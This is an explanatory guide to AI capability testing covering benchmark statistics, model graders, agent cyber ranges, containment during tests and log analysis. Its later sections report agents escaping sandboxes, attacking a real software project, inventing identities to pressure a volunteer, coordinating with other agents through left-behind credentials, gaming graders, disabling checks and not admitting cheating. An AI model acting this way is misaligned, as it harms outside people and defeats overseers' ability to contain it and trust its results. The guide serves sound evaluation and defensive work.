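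The percentages are only a starting point. The Network says in a footnote that what usually matters is the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set. With 50,000 items, a few hundred may be enough for tuning, and there is no reason to use 35,000. With 60 items, the rule leaves 12 to 18 for the final score, and a result of 70% on 15 items has a margin of error of more than 20 points either way. It would be better to tune on a similar benchmark and keep all 60 for the score. Testers who measure a product as it is sold, without tuning anything, need no tuning set. Related items, such as ten functions from the same program, should all go into the same set, because splitting them randomly would mean tuning on near-copies of the final test items.

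Testers need a rule for which failures they may fix during the final run, because otherwise they could keep fixing failures until they liked the score. Guidance from METR (2024) separates spurious failures from real ones. A server crash is a spurious failure, so testers can fix the problem and run the item again. Real failures include the model misreading the code. Testers should try hard to overcome these during tuning, but any that remain in the final run count against the model.

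Testers should record which settings they tried and rejected, and how long they spent tuning. A low score after one afternoon of tuning is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve in six months.

### Letting a model grade the answers

A simple program can check whether the model pointed to the right line of code, but not whether its explanation of the attack makes sense. Experts would need weeks to read thousands of explanations, so evaluators often have another language model grade them using a rubric, a marking scheme written with experts in the field. The ministry's rubric might give no points for the wrong flaw, one for the right flaw without a workable attack, and two for the right flaw with a workable attack.

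The Network wants evaluators to check such a grader against human judgement on a representative sample. The way they compare the two matters. Say experts and the grader both mark the same 100 explanations as right or wrong, and agree on 90 of them:

| | Grader: right | Grader: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: right | 83 | 2 |
| Experts: wrong | 8 | 7 |

The grader's 90% agreement with the experts is only five percentage points higher than a grader that passed every answer would have reached. It passed 8 of the 15 wrong answers, and its grades would give a success rate of 91%, compared with the experts' 85%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement.

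The ministry could tighten the rubric and check again on a new sample. It could also correct the result with a technique called prediction-powered inference. In the simplest version of this technique, the grader marks all the answers, and the evaluator adjusts the average by the error found in the human-marked sample, in this case down by 6 points. The reported margin of error has to include the uncertainty in this correction, which is based on only 100 answers.

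Model graders can be inconsistent from one run to the next, and they may share the biases of the model they are marking. Using several graders or rubrics helps. It also helps to have two experts mark a sample of answers independently, since a grader cannot be expected to match experts who disagree with each other. If a fixed rule can score the answers, it is usually safer than a model.

The Network also warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score easily. The ministry could make scoring much easier by dropping the explanations and asking only whether each function has a flaw, but if half of them do, random guessing would score about 50%.

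### Small runs, the full run and the logs

The evaluation code should be in separate parts, so that testers can change the model or the grader without rewriting the rest. Each version needs a number, because even a small change to the scoring can make old and new results impossible to compare. A toolkit such as Inspect or Moonshot handles queries, errors and record-keeping, so evaluators avoid the mistakes they might make writing that code themselves. Larger operations also need infrastructure such as safe places to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to model providers, and the computing power to host models. UK AISI has published guidance on this infrastructure.

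The Network advises doing smaller runs before the full one. The ministry's testers might first run five items and read every answer in full. They may find that the scoring program marks "line 42" wrong because it expects "42", or that the model runs out of space before it finishes. They can also compare early scores with those the developer or others have published. A large gap may mean that the provider is running the model in a degraded form, or that the testers have set it up wrongly. After fixing any problems, they try a larger batch, and they start the full run only when no new problems turn up.

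During the full run, testers should save the prompts, the answers and the grader's reasoning, and record the exact versions of the model and the code, the provider and all the settings. They should label each run as debugging, tuning or final, so that nobody later mistakes a trial for the result.

Reading the logs often shows why a model got its score. If a model got 60 of 200 items wrong, 20 of those might be refusals. It would then have solved 140 of the 180 items it attempted, or 78%, and an attacker who got past the safeguards might have a success rate closer to that. Automated searches can find common refusal phrases, and another model can scan for subtler problems if people check a sample of its findings. Logs are also the main place to look for cheating and for signs that the model detected that it was being tested.

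### What a score of 70% means

The ministry's model got 140 of the 200 items in the evaluation set right, or 70%. A different set of 200 similar functions would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent items, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives a range of about 64% to 76%. If the ministry repeated the test with many new sets of items, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the model's true success rate. The interval covers only the luck of which items came up and how the model happened to answer them. A contaminated benchmark or a lenient grader can shift the score by more than 6 points without widening the interval at all.

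If a second model scores 75% on a separate set of 200 items, its standard error is 3.1 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(3.2² + 3.1²), or about 4.5 points. The 95% interval for the 5-point gap therefore runs from about −4 to +14 points. This interval includes zero, so the test has not established that the second model is better, but it has not shown that the two are equally good either. A power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs, gives about 1,250 items per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points.

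A cheaper solution is to give both models the same 200 items and compare their results on each one. Only the items that one model solves and the other fails help to tell them apart. If the second model alone solves *b* items and the first alone solves *c*, the standard error of the gap is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. The table shows three ways the same scores of 70% and 75% could arise.

| Solved only by the second model | Solved only by the first model | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
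|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2.2 points | 0.7 to 9.3 points |
| 35 | 25 | 3.9 points | −2.6 to 12.6 points |
| 45 | 35 | 4.5 points | −3.7 to 13.7 points |

In the top row, the models mostly succeed and fail on the same items, and the paired comparison narrowly favours the second model. In the bottom row, their successes are unrelated, so pairing does not help. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the two totals alone, which is another reason to keep the results for each item.

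Asking each question several times reduces the effect of chance on the model's score, but it does not increase the number of questions. Five attempts at each of 200 questions give 1,000 answers, and treating these as 1,000 independent questions would give a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too small. The evaluator should first average the attempts at each question and then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

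That calculation suits a claim about security flaws of this kind in general. A claim about these particular 200 functions has less uncertainty, because the items are fixed and only the answers vary. NIST AI 800-3, a statistical companion to the draft guide, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar items. The trade site ExecutiveGov reported that the two can differ and need different calculations. NIST recommends a type of statistical model that also estimates how difficult each item is, and tried it on 22 frontier AI models and three common benchmarks. In many cases the statistical model estimated uncertainty more precisely than current methods, but it must be correctly specified to do so. For a single test like the ministry's, the simple formula is a reasonable start.

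### Counting the attempts

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. With 20 attempts, it rises to 88%. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. Two evaluators could correctly report 10% and 65% for the same model on the same task if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten, so a score means little without the number of attempts.

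The calculation works for one item with a known success rate, but it is easy to misapply to a whole benchmark. A model that always solves a tenth of the items and never solves the rest would average 10% on single attempts, and would still score 10% with ten attempts at each item. Testers therefore cannot work out pass@10 from the average of single attempts and have to run at least ten attempts at each item.

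Pass@k is a sensible measure when the user can easily recognise a success and discard the failures. An attacker can often do this by testing each attack on a copy of the target software. Pass@k is a bad measure for a system whose mistakes reach the public. A model that handles a task correctly 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of getting ten such tasks right in a row. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University drew on their research on AI agents to urge NIST to consider reliability as well as average accuracy.

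### Testing the whole system

The ministry's test concerns a model, but an organisation that deploys a model has to test the whole system. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains how this changes the testing. For instance, a model that makes things up may give a false historical date. A customer service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments might send the refund.

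The test environment should therefore match real use. A retailer testing its refund agent wants the safeguards on, unlike the ministry, which wanted them off to see the most its model could do. The retailer also wants the test to include the agent's memory of earlier conversations and accurate copies of its tools. Evaluators should reach the system the way customers do, but the test should be isolated from the live systems so that it does not pay out real refunds.

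Most organisations have to build their own test data, as most did in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot. Singapore AISI suggests listing topics, types of failure and levels of difficulty, then choosing cases from each. Testing a tool that writes up medical consultations requires real summaries of conversations between doctors and patients rather than multiple-choice questions about medicine. The cases should also include vague requests, hostile users and different kinds of customer. Evaluators can use a model to produce variations on a good starting set, but experts should check the variations and compare them with records of real use.

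A final score of right or wrong may not be enough. The refund agent might pay the correct amount after looking at another customer's account. It might also tell a customer that it has sent a refund when it has not, so evaluators should compare what the agent did with what it said it did. For a system with a fixed procedure, they can check that it took the right steps in the right order. An agent that chooses its own steps may succeed in a way nobody planned, so it makes more sense to check the final state of the records.

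The right measure also depends on the use. A hiring tool that must not miss good candidates needs high recall, which is the share of suitable people it finds. A content filter that must not remove legitimate posts needs high precision, which is the share of removed posts that did break the rules. Speed and cost also matter, because a system can give excellent answers and still be too slow or expensive to use.

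No universal pass mark exists for such systems. Singapore AISI suggests comparing a system with its previous version, with people doing the same job or with similar products. Some failures, such as leaking a customer's data, may be unacceptable however well the system scores on average, and the organisation should fix and retest each one it finds. Even if 200 independent test conversations produce no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, which is about 150 leaks a day for a service with 10,000 daily conversations. A system on that scale needs many more tests for its worst failures, and monitoring after launch.

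When a test reveals a problem, the evaluator can examine each component separately. A leak might start when the agent calls a tool or when it writes its answer, and each would need a different fix. The organisation can keep the failed cases and run them again after every update, because a change to one component can bring back an old fault.

This kind of testing has fewer settled methods than model testing. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals, but it was still a draft when comments closed in October. Results are also hard to compare. If one bank's chatbot scores 92% on that bank's own test and another bank's chatbot scores 95% on a different test, a regulator cannot tell from the scores which chatbot is safer.

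## Testing AI agents and containing them during the test

The ministry's 200 functions test whether a model can recognise a security flaw in a short piece of code. An attacker also has to find a way through a whole network, recover when something fails and keep going for hours. To learn whether a model can do that by itself, evaluators have to run it as an agent and give it something to act on. Such a test takes longer and costs more than a set of questions. It can also harm people outside the test, as several evaluators found in the summer of 2026.

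### What an agent test adds

An agent test puts the model in an environment, such as a group of simulated computers with files and user accounts, and gives it tools for acting there. The agent repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses what to do next. A run ends when the agent reaches its goal, gives up or uses up its budget. Evaluators set the budget in hours, money or tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Agent tests can cover more than hacking. The Network's joint exercise also covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, according to AISI.

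Long tasks are hard to score fairly. Suppose a task has 32 steps, and an agent that fails any of them fails the task. With a 90% chance of success at each step, the agent finishes in about 3% of runs (0.9³²), and a tester who makes ten runs will probably see no successes. At 95% per step it finishes in 19% of runs, and at 99% in 72%. This is a simplification, because real agents can often retry a failed step, but it helps explain why scores on long tasks can jump from zero to nearly 100% from one model to the next, and why evaluators give partial credit to runs that complete part of the task.

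Results also vary from run to run, since one early choice can send an agent down a completely different path. Evaluators can address this by repeating the test, but when each run takes a day, they tend to have ten or twelve results instead of hundreds.

### How a simulated network is built and scored

The AI Security Institute calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. Specialists build them out of computers, services and vulnerabilities. They traditionally arrange the vulnerabilities in a chain that leads from first access to a final goal, such as a protected piece of data. Because the builders know the chain, they can measure how far each run gets.

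One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network and has 32 steps. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs, and that it averaged 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from its three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged only about 18 steps, not much better than Opus 4.6.

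A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This is double the earlier count, but two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes out of ten about a quarter of the time. The later version's success on a second range, an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, is better evidence of progress.

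These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent did not need to avoid detection. Their designers had also included a route for the agent to find.

### The Zero Energy result

UK AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has no planted attack path. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to design, build and secure the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. UK AISI built it to find out whether models can discover and exploit an attack path in such a network by themselves (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

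The institute tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. No human helped the models. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute called "original and experimental security research" and had not seen in its ranges before. The models solved Zero Energy the first time anyone used it, though the institute had expected it to remain difficult for some time.

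GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is good evidence that it is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would do this only about one time in twenty. Because all 12 runs were on the same network, they are much weaker evidence that it is reliable on company networks in general. The private evaluator Irregular got a more mixed result when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

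### What the conditions do to the conclusion

UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. The results apply more directly to someone who steals the model, gets round the safeguards or has approved access to a more permissive version. OpenAI offers such a version to vetted security users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Estimating the danger from the public version would also require testing the safeguards.

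Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring them. A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for an alert security team to notice an intruder and shut it out. But the model might have worked more quietly if it had needed to. The test cannot show whether a security team would have stopped it, so it does not support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended company and stay there.

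A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore evidence about getting from a foothold to the goal, but little evidence about breaking in from outside. Starting from a foothold is a reasonable test, since real attackers often get one by stealing a password, but it isn't the test the institute meant to run. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

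Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access during the test, so they could not look things up or download tools as an attacker would. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

Thesis9 quotes the institute as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the models' ability under these conditions, because they did at least this much and might do more with more effort. But the results are not a minimum for a live network with defenders, where the same models might do worse.

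UK AISI also considers the results to support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber security, the top level of the company's risk thresholds. One criterion for that level is whether a model can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this, except that it has no defenders and gives the model a head start.

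### Why a result needs its budget

If UK AISI had stopped every run after five hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored zero, because its quickest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes. With a limit of 15.4 hours, it would have scored about 50%, and GPT-6 Astra would have scored well below that. These estimates assume that the agents would have worked the same way under a limit. The same model could therefore have looked harmless, moderately capable or perfect on the same network, depending on the time limit, which many readers would not think to ask about.

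Headlines can mislead in the other direction. Press coverage emphasized the five hours taken by the quickest run, which cost an estimated $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

A larger token budget helps because an agent can abandon a failing approach and try another, or check its work. UK AISI and Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber security. In later work summarised by AISI, raising the usual caps changed the models' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. If newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones, a low cap hides some of the improvement, and governments get less warning than they should.

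On The Last Ones, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens a run, and scores were still rising at that limit. Long runs cost much more, so the institute had less evidence from them. It ran three older models 15 times each with up to 10 million tokens, but only five times with up to 100 million.

If an agent fails a task after going in circles for the last half of its budget, a larger budget would probably not have helped, but if it was still making progress when the run ended, the test is inconclusive. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but UK AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The comparison shows that the Astra models are far more capable at a similar task, but not that the older model is incapable of it.

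Evaluators also need to consider success rates and costs together. For example, an agent that succeeds in a quarter of its runs at $30 each would cost an attacker an average of $30 ÷ 0.25 = $120 per success, less than an agent that always succeeds but costs $168 per run. This comparison assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. They do on a network whose defenders respond to alarms, so the reliable agent may be more dangerous there.

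An evaluator should therefore set the budget at what the relevant attackers could afford, and report the success rate at several budgets up to that limit. Nearly all criminal groups could afford $168. If the evaluator is short of money, UK AISI's free tool optstop can direct spending to tests whose results are still uncertain and stop those whose estimates are already precise.

### The incidents of July 2026

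Before that summer, UK AISI often gave agents in its cyber tests open internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. On Saturday 25 July it started an evaluation with this access. On Tuesday morning its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that an agent had been trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and within about an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

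UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs, which covered seven models and two ranges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to approve its code, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

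No agent had to break out of anything, because the internet connection was there on purpose. The institute traced the behaviour to several causes:

- In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. This does not explain everything, since agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.
- Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. OpenAI (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, confirms that the prompt listed which networks were in scope and named some systems that were not, but left this out.
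- The monitoring that caught the problem was general security monitoring. No one was watching the evaluation itself as it ran.
- The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

It could not determine how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. This hardly matters for containment, because the agent would still have been dealing with a real person even if it had mistaken the volunteer for part of the exercise.

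The incident also affected the test's measurements, because some runs helped others. Such runs are not independent, so the usual margins of error do not apply to them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

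The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face that month had started in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. Unlike UK AISI, OpenAI had tried to block access to the outside, but the models found a way through. According to the software company SoftwareSeni, the two experimental models broke in to steal the answers to their evaluation. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, adds that the intrusion involved previously unknown vulnerabilities.

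Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In one exercise, the target's made-up name happened to belong to a real website, and the model broke into that site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that several models took offensive action in the real world after such errors. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and also blamed a misconfigured third-party environment. It suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and had resumed them by 31 August, Reuters reported.

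A sandbox can also leak information to an agent that never escapes it. In April 2026 UK AISI published an experiment in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there. A month earlier, the institute had introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. Evaluators can now test a sandbox with the kind of agent they plan to run in it.

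### What UK AISI paused and changed

After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, dated 1 October 2026, it announced that it could resume most evaluation activity that week. So for most of September it could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on new American models, even if the White House had not asked the companies to withhold those models.

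Before resuming testing, the institute made the three changes it had promised. First, staff now have to justify any internet access for a cyber test, and the ranges have finer controls on what an agent can reach. The institute already had such controls in all its other evaluations. Second, live monitoring can now flag or block actions outside the test's scope. Third, the institute now designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and checks beforehand that the intended route to a solution works.

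Zero Energy ran without internet access, which made it safer but also less like a real attack and harder to compare with earlier tests in which agents could go online. A controlled store of approved tools inside the range would restore some of the realism.

The work was unfinished in October, when the institute called it a first phase covering "most" evaluation activity. In August the institute had also promised to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and to arrange an independent review by METR, whose scope the two were still discussing.

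Containment is no less necessary for newer models. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Mythos 5 had tried the same kind of attack in July.

### The Australian guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, has since published general advice on the subject. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), published on 12 November, is for organisations that test agents' cyber abilities or plan to use agents in their own defence. It focuses on tests in which an agent can run code or has tools, credentials or network access, and on tests with weakened safeguards. It does not cover agents in everyday operation.

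The Directorate recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Permissions should be narrow, and credentials should expire quickly and be easy to revoke. Operators should rehearse an emergency shutdown, and organisations should fix the weaknesses that each test or incident reveals.

The Australian Directorate warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. UK AISI similarly concluded that containment should not depend on the model's compliance with its boundaries. Telling an agent not to contact real people is still worthwhile, since the lack of such an instruction may have contributed to the July incident, but the network also has to block the agent if it ignores the instruction.

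The Directorate writes mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests, and pays more attention than UK AISI to governance, credentials and rehearsed shutdowns. UK AISI says more about the task itself. The Directorate's key actions include no equivalent of UK AISI's check that the task can be solved as intended, although an impossible task may push an agent towards forbidden solutions. An organisation that followed only the Directorate's list could run a badly designed test in a secure environment.

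### Decisions to take before the test starts

After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping rules and incident reports. The checklist below combines those topics with lessons from the British tests and the Australian advice.

1. What claim is the test meant to support? For a network, decide whether the agent starts outside or with a foothold, and verify its actual access before the first run.
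2. What counts as success, and what earns partial credit? Have a person or another agent confirm that the intended solution works.
3. How many runs will each model get, and how will the report treat runs that technical faults cut short?
4. What is the limit on tokens, time and money, and at which points below it will testers record the score?
5. Which safeguards will be off, and who at the evaluator and the developer has approved this?
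6. What may the agent touch? Write the limits into its instructions, including what it may do online, and enforce them in the network.
7. Does it need the internet at all? If so, someone should justify this in writing and restrict access to named sites. Check that no invented company or website in the test has a real namesake.
8. Which credentials will it hold, when do they expire and who can revoke them?
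9. Could one run leave anything behind that another could find?
10. Who will watch the test live, including at night and at weekends, and which actions will stop it automatically?
11. Has the team rehearsed the shutdown with this set-up?
12. Whom will the evaluator tell if something goes wrong, and how soon? UK AISI found its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. An agreement can set a shorter deadline and cover affected outsiders too, whatever comes of calls to make incident reports mandatory.
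13. Who will go through these answers again when the next model arrives?

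## Checking whether a test result can be trusted

Suppose the evaluator reports a score of 70% on the ministry's test, give or take 6 points. That margin covers only chance, not faults such as looked-up answers or a bug in the marking program. The evidence of such faults is in the logs, which record what the model received, what it wrote, which tools it used and how the grader marked the outcome. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's score is not credible without them. An agent gets the same score whether it passes a task through skill or by using a solution file that someone left in the test environment.

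### Reading the logs

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that included staff of the British and American institutes, describes a method for analysing test logs. The analyst first decides what the analysis is for, gathers the logs in a database and reads some of them. The analyst then narrows the question to something observable, builds a scanner to search for it and checks the scanner against human judgement before using the results. A scanner can be a simple search for certain words or a language model that reads each transcript.

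Dubois and colleagues suggest first reading the runs most likely to reveal a fault, such as successes in suspiciously few steps, runs that stopped near a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

Their worked example concerns unintended refusals. They ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that each hide a secret string called a flag, with ten runs per exercise. The scores were unexpectedly low, and in the transcripts they found agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" turned up only a few cases, because models refuse in many different ways. So they built a scanner that uses a language model to sort the results into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal.

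Refusals lower the score. Testers who find them can rerun the refused items with other prompts or ask the developer for a version of the model with weaker safeguards. If neither is possible, they can at least report how many failures were refusals.

A search also misses anything outside the logs it covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found the three break-ins the company disclosed on 30 July. The scan did not cover a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth case. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other case of similar severity. An auditor should therefore begin by asking for a list of every run, including abandoned ones,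 and checking that each has a log.

### Cheating

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports what the American centre, then still called CAISI, found when it searched its old logs. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers built it. The model's intent makes no difference to the measurement. In "solution contamination", the agent finds the answer somewhere it should not have been available. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

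| Benchmark | What agents did | Minimum share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that it passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the target server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

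The internal CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks in this analysis, and several models found the same loopholes, so a few badly built tasks could distort the whole score. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. According to CAISI, every model tried to guess a flag on Cybench at least once, and none succeeded.

Successful cheating raises a model's score and makes models that keep to the rules look worse by comparison. It can affect results far more than most of the shares in the table suggest. According to CAISI's *Background*, the testing company Scale AI found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are available. Signs of cheating in the logs may include a web search for the task's name, a change to a test file, or a correct answer with no work leading to it.

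CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* starts with closing the loopholes. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in its cyber tests it lets agents access only software packages and approved sites. Designers can also add checks the agent does not know about and remove files that reveal the solution. Testers need to state the rules precisely. CAISI once forbade agents to look up "any additional information" about a flaw, although it thought downloading the program's source code was perfectly reasonable. A model that obeyed such a rule could score lower than it should. If an agent breaks a clear rule and succeeds, testers can discard the run or count it as a failure.

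Newer models cheat too. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model that the British institute checked for cheating attempted it in some cyber tests. The institute found no clear link between capability and cheating, although earlier research on deliberately impossible tasks had found that more capable models generally cheated more. The institute thinks the details of a model's training matter a lot.

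Evaluators cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published capability results, but it cannot rule out missed cases. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can make a whole evaluation unreliable, not just a few items.

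### Faulty tasks, degraded models and bad graders

A task can also be impossible to pass. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They then used language models to check whether the marking was right, and checked each question by hand.

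Half of the 50 tasks had faults. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent would solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. These figures imply that the agents reliably solved almost none of the faulty tasks, since 20.8% of 50 is 10.4 and 40% of 25 is 10. Because the search for faults started from failures, it was less likely to find tasks that were too easy to pass.

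Sometimes an agent fails a sound task because it lacks a tool it needs. In studies that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks in some cases, and supplying missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. These faults are easy to find because the same message, such as "command not found", recurs across many logs.

A degraded copy of a model can be hard to spot. The provider may have cut costs, or a software bug may be cutting off the input or formatting the prompts wrongly. The score usually falls, and readers mistake the lower score for the real model's ability. Logs may contain garbled text or broken tool commands, but the only sign may be slightly worse answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers the risk greatest when evaluators host a model themselves. It advises comparing early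 results with published scores, which will reveal a large gap, though the developer's own score may be too high. Evaluators can also repeat a few fixed items during the test to check whether the provider has changed something partway through.

Graders can give scores that are too high or too low. The ministry's grader was too lenient, but Kirgis and colleagues cite two real cases in which scores were too low. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overly strict marking in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Grading errors are easy to correct if the evaluator has saved the answers, because it can mark them again without rerunning the model.

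Evaluators tend to look for bugs when a score seems too low. If they stop once the score seems about right, they will fix the bugs that lowered it and leave those that raised it. An auditor should read a sample of successes as carefully as the failures.

### Checking the scanner against people

A scanner that reads thousands of transcripts can also go wrong. Dubois and colleagues found that theirs sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of judging the transcript. To validate a scanner, they recommend sampling every category of its results, including transcripts in which it found nothing. People then label the sample, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers. One careful person may be enough for an objective question, such as whether a command failed, but questions on which people will disagree, such as whether an answer is harmful, need several.

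The refusal scanner agreed with the human label on 99.0% of 400 samples across the four categories. On the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998 out of 1. A single researcher supplied the labels. The team then widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, and checked the revised scanner against the same validation set, although a fresh sample would have been better evidence.

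High accuracy means much less when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain successful cheating. A scanner that never flagged anything would be 99.7% accurate. A useful one might find 27 of the 30 and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, so only 27 of its roughly 127 flags would be correct. People can read 127 transcripts, but reading all of the other 9,873 is much harder. If they read 300 of those and find no cheating, the rate of cheating among the 9,873 could still be about 1%, or nearly 100 missed cases. Evaluators should therefore report the number of cases they find as a minimum.

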